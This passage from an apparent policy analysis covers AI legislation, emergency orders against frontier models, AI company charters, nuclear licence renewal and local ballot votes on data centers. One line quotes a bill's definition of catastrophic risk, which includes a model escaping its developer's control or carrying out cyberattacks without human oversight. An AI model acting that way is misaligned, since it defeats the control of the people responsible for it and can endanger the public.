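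| Law or bill | Who reviews, and what | How often | How the public is involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology reviews definitions | Yearly | Listed groups give input; the legislature decides |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Licensed private organisations report on risks and testing | Yearly | Through the legislature and attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | State office reports and can write rules | Yearly reports; rules at any time | Comments on proposed rules |
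| Illinois SB 315 | Outside auditors examine developers | Yearly from 2028 | Published audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary reviews rules and thresholds | Yearly for safety-plan rules; every two years for thresholds | Comments on proposed rules |

The FRONTIER Act would give the public stronger formal rights to be heard than SB 53 does. Anyone could comment on a proposed federal rule, and federal law lets anyone petition an agency to change one. But the Under Secretary couldn't lower the compute threshold, even if commenters asked. The bill also exempts its licensed assessors' reports from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders would have less evidence to cite. Californians would take their requests to the state legislature, which can change any part of SB 53.

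### After the midterm elections

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December, possibly as part of a larger package. On 3 November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. They will take over in January with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate.

In November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal law, require more incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

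Floor preemption would answer Carson's main objection, because Illinois could keep its audits and add to them. But it can be difficult to decide which law is more stringent. Suppose a state requires incident reports within three days, but only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, while the federal law allows fifteen days but covers every frontier developer. If a court compared each requirement separately, developers might have to follow the stricter part of each law. If it compared the laws as a whole, the state might lose its three-day deadline. A bill that specified which comparison to use would avoid years of litigation.

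Companies would also have less reason to support a bill with floor preemption. The main thing the original bill offered them was a single national standard, and under floor preemption they could still face fifty different sets of stricter rules. Some might accept it to avoid something worse from a Democratic Congress, while others might prefer no federal law.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't become law by then die, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Democrats probably couldn't pass the new version alone, because the 56 Democrats in the new Senate would need four Republicans to end debate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house. If everyone voted, that would be 290 votes in the House, including about 31 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including about 11 Republicans.

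Republicans who want full preemption have lost their majorities, but they can probably still block a federal floor that states could exceed. Democrats can block full preemption. Unless the parties compromise, Congress will therefore most likely pass neither for now, and the states will keep their powers. Axios suggested before the election that a Democratic House would probably build on the party's own AI framework and not necessarily on Trahan's deal with Obernolte, which would make it harder to win Republican votes.

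The states may move sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. Most legislatures convene in January, and California's will have the first recommendations under SB 53 by then if the Department of Technology meets its deadline. Legislators who want to tighten their states' AI laws have at least one session to do it before a new federal law is likely to stop them. If Congress later chose floor preemption, their stricter rules would survive. If it revived Section 9 as Obernolte and Trahan first wrote it, a state that had acted quickly would have more to lose, and more companies would have a reason to ask Congress to act.

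## Who can challenge an emergency order or a licensing decision?

Legislatures write rules for a whole industry, but officials also make decisions about individual companies. They may suspend a model they think is dangerous or decide whether a company can operate. The company usually has a right to be heard, but other people often don't.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce stop a frontier model by emergency order. Trahan hadn't released the full text of her rewrite by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the July bill is the latest complete version.

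### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary could issue an order on finding that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

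- help someone make or release a weapon, in a way that isn't publicly available
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

Harms that build up gradually, such as job losses or biased decisions, don't count.

The bill defines an "imminent" risk as one that is "present or impending", which may be a looser standard than the word suggests. A risk can be present long before any harm is close, so the Secretary could arguably suspend a model because of a dangerous ability it has today. A court might read "imminent" more strictly.

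An order could restrict training, release or the company's internal use, and it could apply only to certain users. It would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgement. It takes effect when the developer receives it, on day 0.
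3. The developer has until day 10 to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by day 40 at the latest.
4. The provisional order ends by day 45, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
5. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one ends. This requires a written finding and lasts 90 days.
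6. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, so a series of short orders could keep a model off the market for years. Each order expires unless the official who imposed it renews it.

At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A hearing officer can preside, but the Secretary chooses that officer. The developer can also apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

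Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C. can review an order, and appeals go to the federal appeals court there. The district court must set a schedule within ten days, but the order normally stays in force while the case continues. The judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one. If Commerce had used this power against Anthropic in June 2026, a provisional order could have covered all eighteen days that the models were unavailable, and no court could have reviewed whether the evidence justified it.

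Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a deliberate violation could mean up to ten years in prison. The Secretary must send each order to four congressional committees within three days and report to them twice a year. The committees can't veto an order, so Congress would have to pass a law to end one.

### Who could contest an order

A customer who depends on a suspended model couldn't request a hearing or apply to have the order lifted. The customer might not even see the order, because the Secretary is only required to publish final orders.

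The bill doesn't specify who can sue over a final order. General administrative law lets people sue if an agency's action harms them, so a customer who lost money would have a good argument. The government could respond by citing *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), where the Supreme Court held that consumers couldn't challenge federal orders on milk prices, because Congress had given review rights to milk handlers but not consumers. Section 8 repeatedly gives rights to developers and never mentions customers, so a court might similarly decide that customers can't sue.

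Companies that build on someone else's model have more to lose. An order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind anyone who knew about it and worked with the developer on the suspended activity. A small company that had fine-tuned the model with the developer's help could therefore face the same penalties without having had a hearing. If prosecutors then took it to court for breaking a final order, it couldn't argue there that the order was invalid.

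Section 8 would also be the only legal way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop officials who tried another way. The bill gives nobody else that right, so customers couldn't use it if a company quietly agreed to an improper restriction to stay on good terms with the government.

State attorneys general could help enforce other parts of the bill but have no role in Section 8. In a Q&A on the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said that sharing enforcement with the states would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". Emergency orders would have that weakness, because only the Secretary could issue them and only the US attorney general could enforce them.

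### Who could contest a refusal

The bill gives nobody a way to contest the Secretary's refusal to act. If a licensed assessor checking one of the largest developers found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would have no deadline for responding and would not have to explain a refusal. The twice-yearly reports to Congress would have to list the orders issued, but not the referrals that led to no order.

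A lawsuit over the Secretary's refusal to issue an order would probably fail. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the use of the drugs in executions. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Congress can overcome the presumption by specifying when an agency must act, but under Section 8 the Secretary only "may" issue an order.

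People can demand a rule more easily than an emergency order. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), states and environmental groups challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court ruled that the agency had to base its decision on the law and the science. People who think frontier models are too dangerous could petition Commerce for stricter rules on safety plans and challenge a refusal in court. This would take months or years, so it couldn't replace an emergency order.

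| Who | Contesting an order | Contesting a refusal to issue one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Hearing, application to lift it, then court | No reason to |
| Customers, and companies that build on the model | Possibly in court, after a final order | No clear way |
| People who fear the model | No right to argue for a stricter order | No clear way, but they can report incidents |
| State attorneys general | No special right | No special right |
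| Congress | By passing a law | By passing a law |

Members of the public could send Commerce confidential reports of safety incidents. Commerce would have to review developers' reports, but it could ignore reports from the public.

### Standing and public comment

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the challenged decision caused and a court could remedy. A customer who has lost access to a model can usually show this. Someone who fears harm from the model has a harder time, even though American courts don't apply the EU rule that a law must affect the challenger differently from everyone else.

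The appeals court that would hear these cases is particularly wary of claims about risk. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a case about tyre-pressure warning systems, it required both a substantially increased risk of harm and a substantial probability of harm. A challenge based on a 1% chance that a model would cause a catastrophe might therefore fail, even though a 1% risk of collapse would be unacceptable in a new bridge.

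Notice and comment lets people influence an agency rule even if they lack standing to sue, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency ignores an important objection. Emergency orders would skip this process because they concern one developer and may be urgent.

The public could still have a say before any emergency by commenting on the Secretary's methods for judging catastrophic risks, when there is time to argue about how much evidence should be enough. If the Secretary has published such methods, the finding behind a final order must include a technical assessment that uses them. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish methods or invite comments on them.

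### When the evidence is secret

There are good reasons to keep some evidence secret. An order must describe what makes the model dangerous, and criminals could learn from a full description what to ask the model for. The bill therefore lets the Secretary redact published orders to protect national security or trade secrets, with a description of what was removed and why.

Secrecy makes it harder to get standing. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organizations lacked standing to challenge surveillance under Section 702 because they couldn't show that the government would collect their communications. Only the government knew whose messages it was collecting. Someone who suspected that classified tests had shown a model to be dangerous would have a similar problem.

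Secrecy also weakens public comment. In 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington sent back pollution limits for cement plants, partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had not shown commenters its test data in time. A rule based on classified tests of a model's skill with pathogens would be just as hard to criticise, even if the Commerce Department read every comment.

Congress could partly make up for this, since its committees could receive classified material. But legislators may also prefer to meet in private. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticises nine closed forums that Senator Chuck Schumer organised after asking for AI legislation in 2023. Technology executives spoke to senators there, and neither the press nor the public could assess their claims. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the closed meetings for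 the failure of later AI bills, although Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations.

A 1997 British law introduced special advocates in national security immigration cases to deal with secret evidence. These security-cleared lawyers see the evidence and argue for the person who can't see it. Once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss the case with that person, and many have complained that this stops them from finding an innocent explanation.

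Courts have also made the system more useful by requiring some disclosure. In 2009, Britain's highest court ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements without a trial, must be told enough about the case against them to instruct their advocates. The government revoked at least two orders rather than disclose more. The same year, Canada's government withdrew secret evidence against Adil Charkaoui, whom it had accused of terrorist links, after a judge ordered it to reveal more, and the case collapsed. These outcomes suggest that secret evidence sometimes goes unchallenged because nobody can test it, although a government might also drop a sound case to protect a source.

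The United States has a version closer to what AI would need. Since 2015, the court that supervises surveillance under Section 702 has been able to appoint outsiders with security clearance to argue for privacy in important cases. In 2018, they argued that the FBI's rules for searching Americans' messages broke the law. The court largely agreed, and the FBI had to start recording the reasons for such searches. The outsiders spoke for people who couldn't have sued because they didn't know the government had collected their messages.

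Publishing this court's rulings has also helped. In 2023, officials released a redacted ruling that revealed more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. The next year, the House came within one vote of requiring warrants. The disclosure probably wasn't the only cause, but it gave campaigners evidence they couldn't have gathered themselves.

Under Section 8, the developer would already see the evidence, so a cleared advocate would be more useful to people outside the hearing than to the developer. For example, the developer and the Secretary might agree to end an order quickly in return for a weak safeguard. An advocate for the public could object that the model was still dangerous or, in another case, that an order would needlessly cut off hospitals. The Secretary could then publish a summary of the decision that left out the dangerous details.

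### A permission that expires

An emergency order stops a company that is otherwise free to operate, while a licensing system requires the company to get permission first. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington state, proposed a licensing system in October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, which is a framework for a law and not yet a bill.

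Every AI company would need a federal charter and reapproval every ten years. Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would decide on the rest. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Executives would certify their company's compliance every three months, and each board would have to include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

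When a law with a sunset clause expires, companies become free to do what it restricted, but when a charter expires, the company loses a permission it is still required to have. The company therefore has to win a renewal vote, which its critics can stop just by preventing the vote. If charters went through Congress as ordinary bills, 41 senators could usually block a renewal.

Rep. Pramila Jayapal argues that AI can cause harm too quickly for later punishment to stop it, and that fines neither repair the damage nor deter companies. Her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) calls charter requirements "a mandatory price of entry". In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she says companies that break the terms "would get shut down". Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade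 Commission, supports the plan because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public conditions before doing business.

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have opposed legal restrictions on the AI industry in general, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned in March 2026 that an approach "not calibrated for risk" might lead to legal challenges. He said this before the charter was proposed, but the criticism fits the charter better than it fits the FRONTIER Act, because a company would need a charter even if its product were harmless.

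A vote on each large company could also invite favouritism. Congress has held such votes on banks. It chartered the First Bank of the United States for 20 years in 1791, and the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate defeated its renewal in 1811. Congress chartered a second bank in 1816. President Andrew Jackson vetoed that bank's renewal in 1832 and won re-election after making his opposition central to his campaign. Voters had a chance to influence the decision, but the bank had also lent money to politicians and newspaper editors. Senator Daniel Webster, who was one of its lawyers, wrote to complain that his retainer had not been "renewed or refreshed as usual".

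National banks, which Jayapal uses as a model, no longer face renewal votes because their charters have had no expiry date since 1927. Regulators supervise them continuously. Her framework also includes continuous supervision, with inspectors who could order an emergency shutdown. Such supervision probably matters more for safety than reapproval every ten years, because AI can change enormously in that time.

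The framework doesn't define "AI company" or explain how its rules would apply to particular corporate structures. Suppose a supermarket chain worth $50 billion trains its own model to predict how many bananas to order. Depending on the definition, the chain might need an act of Congress to keep operating. If 200 companies were worth more than $1 billion and needed charters, Congress would have to consider an average of 20 renewals a year. A bill would also have to settle what happens when Congress misses a deadline. Shutting down a model used in hospitals would be so disruptive that legislators might keep passing short extensions, as they have with the cyber law.

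### How nuclear licence renewal works

The United States has issued nuclear plants licences that expire for decades. A reactor's first licence lasts up to 40 years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can renew it for up to 20 years at a time. If the operator applies for renewal at least five years before the licence expires, the plant can keep running until the commission decides.

Federal law gives a hearing to anyone "whose interest may be affected". For licence renewals, the commission has generally presumed that people living within about 50 miles of a reactor have standing, so they don't have to prove that an accident is likely. But they must also raise at least one specific objection, backed by facts or expert opinion, usually within 60 days of the official notice. The commission made this test stricter in 1989. Objections are mostly limited to ageing equipment and environmental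 effects, so a resident can't use the renewal hearing to challenge the local evacuation plan.

Opponents rarely stop a renewal. By 2025 the commission had renewed the licences of around 90 reactors and had not refused an application on its merits. This may partly be because applications are well prepared, since staff often require changes before approving them. But it also shows that a right to a hearing does not guarantee a realistic chance of winning.

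They have had partial successes. In 2022, environmental groups persuaded the commission that it had not properly studied the effects of running reactors for up to 80 years. The commission then cut back the 20-year extensions it had already granted to the Turkey Point plant in Florida and the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. After further study, it restored Turkey Point's extension in 2024.

The longest fight was over the Indian Point nuclear plant, north of New York City. Its owner applied to renew its operating licences in 2007, and the state of New York and the environmental group Riverkeeper intervened. One reactor's licence expired in 2013, but the reactor kept running while the case continued. In 2017 the owner agreed to close the plant, partly because electricity prices were low and the state was also using its powers over water and coastal land. The plant shut in 2021, and gas-fired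 power stations replaced much of its electricity. The settlement took ten years to reach, even though New York had more money and legal powers than any residents' group.

Such long cases may become rarer, because President Trump ordered the commission in May 2025 to adopt a one-year deadline for deciding whether existing reactors can keep operating. A charter law could copy the right to a hearing and provide public money for experts so that residents' groups could meet the evidence test. It would need a substitute for the 50-mile rule, because the people an AI model could harm may live anywhere.

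## Can voters change the rules directly?

Residents who oppose a reactor's licence can argue at a hearing, but a commission makes the decision. In some places voters can decide such questions themselves. An initiative is a proposal that citizens put on the ballot by collecting signatures. A referendum is a public vote on something a legislature or council has already passed. Officials can call a referendum, or citizens can call one by petition. Citizens can use an initiative to create a restriction or end an old one, but petitioning for a referendum only lets them block what officials have just passed.

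### From petition to binding rule

The number of signatures required to force a vote varies widely. In Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 800 people, organisers needed 40 for a vote on slowing data center projects, according to The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*. In Ohio, campaigners needed 413,487 for a vote on a constitutional amendment banning data centers above 25 megawatts, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. They missed the 2026 ballot and are trying for 2027.

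Most measures that citizens propose never reach the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Proposed state ballot measures that did not appear on the ballot, 2026* reports that citizens filed an average of 810 state measures per election cycle between 2010 and 2024, and that about 6.3% of them qualified. Serious campaigns have better odds than this, because the total includes proposals whose sponsors never campaigned for them. But even a popular petition can come close to failing. CBS News' *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election* reports that officials in the Georgia county verified 11,065 signatures for a vote on banning data centers, only 94 more than the law required. They set the vote for 12 January 2027.

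Judges or officials may also block a vote because of its subject or an omission in the petition. Kansans can petition for a legislative ordinance, which sets a general rule, but not for an administrative one, which carries out an existing rule (O'Shea Becker, 2026, *Can Kansas voters block data centers?*). A Missouri judge ruled in March 2026 that residents of Independence couldn't hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions left out the legal descriptions of the land.

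A referendum can be an awkward tool for people who want stricter limits. Residents of Mason, Michigan, petitioned against a data center ordinance because they thought it too weak. A vote would have suspended the ordinance for about five months, so the council repealed it instead. This left residents with no rule for the moment, though the mayor pointed out that the council could pass the ordinance again at the next meeting.

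Some countries also set a quorum. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 40 want to lift a limit on AI and 30 want to keep it. If all 70 vote, the limit is lifted. But if the law requires half the electorate to take part, the 30 can block the change by staying at home, because turnout then falls to 40%. Requiring votes in favour from at least a quarter of the electorate instead prevents this tactic, because the 40 are enough whether or not their opponents vote.

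### California's initiatives on AI

Legislators can sometimes rewrite a law that voters have passed. Ohio's legislature can amend an initiative statute immediately, which gives campaigners there a reason to prefer constitutional amendments. California's constitution lets legislators amend or repeal an initiative statute only if voters approve the change or the initiative itself allows it without their approval.

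Sponsors can therefore choose how hard their law will be for legislators to amend. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, which loosened labor rules by letting them treat their drivers as contractors instead of employees. It won with 59% of the vote. Legislators can amend it only by a seven-eighths majority, and only in ways that further its purpose. The same constitutional rule protects Proposition 24, which Californians passed on the same day to tighten privacy law. A simple majority of legislators can amend it, as long as the change serves privacy.

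The threat of an initiative can also push legislators to act without a public vote. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, withdrew an earlier privacy initiative when the legislature passed a privacy law. Similarly, sponsors of an AI initiative turned to the legislature in 2026. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had filed a California initiative in October 2025 to restrict the chatbots that children use. OpenAI filed a rival proposal, and the two sponsors merged them in January 2026. The merged measure needed 546,651 signatures to qualify for the November ballot, but it didn't reach the ballot after the sponsors turned to the legislature. A separate proposal aimed at OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company also didn't reach the ballot.

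### The data center votes of November 2026

The AI votes that did take place were mostly about buildings. Ballotpedia News (2026) found that by August only two statewide measures on data centers had been introduced anywhere in the country, so the decisions fell to cities, villages and counties. Bonatesta breaks down the 40 contests, out of 41 on 3 November, in which voters favoured limits:

| What voters did | Measures | Where |
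| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved a partial ban, for example on large sites | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules, financial guarantees or a duty to hold a public vote | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Approved an advisory statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected a rezoning or other step towards a data center | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
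| Rejected an advisory statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |

Half of the 40 results banned or paused construction, and nine were non-binding. Citizens started more than half of all the measures, according to Capital B, a news outlet that covers Black communities.

The margins were large, and opposition to data centers crossed party lines. Trish (2026), in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, puts the average margin at 49 percentage points and notes that both deeply Republican Edgewater, Florida, and solidly Democratic Alhambra, California, passed bans. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centers by two to one. Evans (2026), in *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot*, reported that Piqua voters also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a Meta data center the year before.

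News outlets gave different totals for the same election. Bonatesta was counting for Ballotpedia, an election reference site. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker from the polling firm Redbud Consulting, drew on Ballotpedia's list but added measures from county offices and local news. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* took its total of 45 from that tracker. Engadget's count of 33 restrictions passed dated from the morning after the vote, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) later reported 44.

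Some differences come from whether measures or communities are counted. Ohio had 21 measures in 18 communities, because Wilmington voted on four parcels separately. Reports that voters "approved" 44 restrictions are also imprecise, since in many places they restricted data centers by voting no. None of this changes the overall result, and the trackers all show Harwood as the only exception.

Harwood's measure would have required public hearings for large industrial projects. About three-quarters of some 430 voters rejected it. Applied Digital was already building a data center there, and a councilman warned that the company might try to detach its site from the city, which would then lose the tax revenue.

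Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, also sided with the industry on 1 December, when they upheld the city's financing for a data center (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The city council had authorised up to $55 billion in bonds, and residents had collected 425 signatures against each of two ordinances. Construction had begun there too. Two towns are weak evidence, but voters may find it easier to refuse a new project than to give up money from one that already exists.

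Two more towns scheduled votes for December, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Hollis, Maine, scheduled a vote on a 180-day moratorium for 8 December. Its town board first proposed covering data centers of at least 25,000 square feet, then lowered the threshold to 2,500. Mandan, North Dakota, scheduled a vote for 15 December on banning data centers that draw 25 megawatts or more.

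### A ban that only voters can lift

The New Republic described a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Local officials can't lift it without another public vote. The city of Ottawa also passed a ten-year ban, but its limit is 25 megawatts of electricity. It won with 72% of the vote, according to O'Shea Becker in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*.

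This arrangement comes from a general Kansas law on citizens' petitions. When voters pass an ordinance by petition, the city can't change it for ten years, though voters can amend or repeal it sooner. Many of Ohio's new limits have similar protection because they are in city charters, and the state constitution requires a public vote to amend a charter. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) counted twelve bans that amended city charters.

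In Ottawa, Kansas, residents needed 658 signatures to bring a data center proposal to the city commission, which then had 20 days to adopt it or call an election (O'Shea Becker, 2026, *Franklin County judge rules data center question will go on Ottawa's November ballot*). The commission did neither, so two residents sued, and in September a judge ordered the vote. Edgerton, El Dorado and Emporia were suing their own constituents over petitions, according to KCUR's *Kansans fear impacts of data centers despite promise of economic benefits* (2026). A judge has since ruled that Edgerton's petition is legislative, and the city will vote on a ten-year ban in the spring, according to KSHB 41's *Edgerton voters to weigh in on 10-year data center ban*.

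There is a good argument for keeping city officials out of the decision. Opponents of data centers complain that officials negotiated with developers in private and signed non-disclosure agreements. If residents distrust the council, a ban the council could lift a month later wouldn't reassure them.

But the lock also stops officials from tightening the ban. Suppose a company designs a data center that recycles its cooling water, uses 90,000 gallons a day and draws as much electricity as a large town. The water limit would allow it, and the city couldn't lower that limit by itself. The city might be able to refuse the project another way, such as through zoning, but otherwise residents would have to organise a second campaign to get the protection they thought they had won. The water limit could weaken as cooling improves, much as a compute threshold weakens when training becomes more efficient.

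A local lock also doesn't bind higher levels of government. The Kansas legislature could override city bans with a statewide law. In Ohio, the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, told WVXU that it hopes to persuade communities to remove their bans and that it also wants a state-level framework. A company that can't persuade a town's voters may have more success with state legislators.

### Votes about power bills and water

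These results don't clearly show what voters think of AI, though they are sometimes read that way. HPPR's *Data center backlash set to sway midterm elections* (2026) reports that some campaigners do object to the technology, including its effects on work and mental health. It also lists electricity costs, water, noise, pollution, lost farmland and secret negotiations, which would all be grievances against a data center that never ran an AI model. Most of the work in operating data centers is still ordinary cloud computing, though AI is the main reason for building new ones.

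Statements by two of the campaigners support this, since neither was asking for less computing. Jessica Christopher, who wrote Ottawa's ban, suggested that Ottawa and two nearby towns could each take a 25-megawatt data center so that no city had to carry the whole burden. Kristin Wade, who gathered signatures in Coweta County and works in technology, told CBS News that data centers are necessary, but she wants them on land already zoned for industry.

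The votes therefore give local governments a strong mandate to control large construction projects but give Congress very little guidance on whether to cap training runs. A company that can't build in Ottawa can build elsewhere and train the same model. Many of the places also voted because residents were already angry enough to start a petition, so they were not a random sample of the country.

Voters' response to new company pledges may show how much of the opposition to data centers is about AI itself. After the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of its data centers' electricity and infrastructure, and a group of data center developers pledged to use less water and deal openly with communities. If the companies keep their pledges and opposition fades, most voters probably cared about bills and water, since the pledges would give people who fear the models themselves no reason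 to change their minds.

### Do voters come back to a restriction?

The data center bans are too new to show whether voters will revisit them. Votes on other technologies go back further, especially in Switzerland, Italy and Taiwan.

| Vote | Turnout | In favour | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland 2005: five-year moratorium on genetically modified crops | 42% | 55.7% | Passed |
| Italy 1987: three limits on nuclear power | 65% | 72% to 81% | Passed |
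| Italy 2011: repeal of the law allowing new nuclear plants | 55% | 94% | Passed |
| Taiwan 2018: repeal of the 2025 deadline for ending nuclear power | 55% | 59.5% | Passed |
| Taiwan 2025: restart of the Maanshan nuclear plant | 29.5% | 74% | Failed |

Swiss citizens can propose a constitutional amendment with 100,000 signatures, and it passes if it wins a majority of voters and of the cantons, the country's member states. In 2005 voters used this process to impose a moratorium on genetically modified crops. It won in every canton, although the government and parliament had opposed it. Parliament has since extended it five times, most recently to the end of 2030. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no particular danger to health or the environment from these crops, but parliament kept extending the moratorium. Opponents could have forced a public vote on any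 extension with 50,000 signatures, but never did.

Swiss voters have been much more active on nuclear power. In 1990, 54.5% approved a ten-year moratorium on new plants. In 2003, 58.4% rejected an initiative to renew it for another ten years. In 2017, 58% approved an energy law that set a stricter limit, a ban on new plants. The government proposed lifting that ban in 2025.

In Italy, a petition with 500,000 signatures can force a referendum to repeal all or part of a law, but the result counts only if more than half of the electorate votes. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted on three questions about the state's power to impose nuclear sites on unwilling communities, payments to towns that hosted plants, and the national electricity company's projects abroad. None of the questions asked whether to close Italy's nuclear plants, but politicians treated the result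 as a rejection of nuclear power, and the last plants closed by 1990.

Silvio Berlusconi's government later passed a law to bring nuclear power back, and voters repealed it in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster. Both Italian votes came soon after a nuclear accident, when fear was high. In 2025 Giorgia Meloni's government approved another proposal to revive nuclear power. The Italian Constitutional Court limits how quickly legislators can undo a referendum. In 2012 it struck down a law on local public services because the law largely restored rules that voters had repealed in 2011, even though nothing relevant had changed since.

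Opponents of change in Italy have learned to defeat referendums by keeping turnout below the quorum. In 2005 campaigners tried to loosen a strict law on fertility treatment and embryo research. Church leaders urged Catholics to stay at home, and turnout was only about 26%, too low for the result to count. Most of those who voted wanted to loosen the law, but its restrictions stayed in force. The Constitutional Court removed some of them in later years.

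A referendum in Taiwan passes only if the votes in favour outnumber those against and equal at least a quarter of the electorate. In August 2025, about 4.34 million people voted to restart Maanshan, subject to safety checks, and 1.51 million voted against. The proposal failed because it needed about 5 million votes in favour. The 2018 vote took place on the same day as local elections, which helps explain its much higher turnout. The failed referendum didn't settle the matter, because Taiwan's economics ministry later approved an assessment that a restart was feasible.

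The quorum can matter more than the balance of opinion. The Swiss crop moratorium won 55.7% of the vote on a turnout of 42%, which means about 23% of the electorate supported it. It passed because Switzerland has no quorum. It would have failed in Italy, because turnout was below half, and in Taiwan, because less than a quarter of the electorate voted for it. A country that wants voters to be able to revise its limits on AI would have to decide whether low turnout means people are content or weren't paying attention.

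### Campaign spending

In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups are much better at defeating ballot initiatives than at passing them. Voters who feel unsure tend to keep the existing rules, and heavy advertising can make them unsure. Still, Proposition 22 suggests that a rich company can buy itself a favourable law.

By that standard, the November votes were a surprising defeat for the industry. Capital B reports an estimate by Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, that companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in making the gap look large, but there is little sign that the industry lost for lack of money. Residents already had opinions about projects near their homes, so advertising may have persuaded fewer of them.

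Most people know far less about training thresholds or safety audits than about their electricity bills, so a company could more easily create doubt about an initiative to limit frontier models than about one on electricity bills. It could also sponsor its own initiative, as OpenAI did in California.

### Yes-or-no questions

Voters can only accept or reject a ballot measure as written, whereas a legislature can amend a bill clause by clause. *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026), from the lobbying firm MultiState, points out that outsiders have little chance to influence an initiative once it qualifies. The Coweta County measure combines the repeal of one rezoning with a countywide ban on data centers. Wade would rather not have an outright ban, but she can't vote for the repeal alone, so she has decided to accept both.

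The wording of a ballot question can also be confusing or slanted. In a 2026 advisory vote on data centers in Wrightstown, Wisconsin, the question was about 60 words long and mentioned video services and utility commitments, according to NBC 26's *Village of Wrightstown voters say 'no' to data center development*. Residents still voted no by 1,033 to 151, so they evidently understood what was at stake. In Harwood, the organiser of the failed measure complained that the town had described it so badly that "even I would've voted no".

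Campaigners can avoid some of these problems by writing a narrower measure. In Perry, Ohio, 87% of voters backed a rule requiring data center developers that ask for tax breaks to put up money to guarantee the local tax revenue they promise. The rule left the village open to a developer willing to take that risk.

### Minorities

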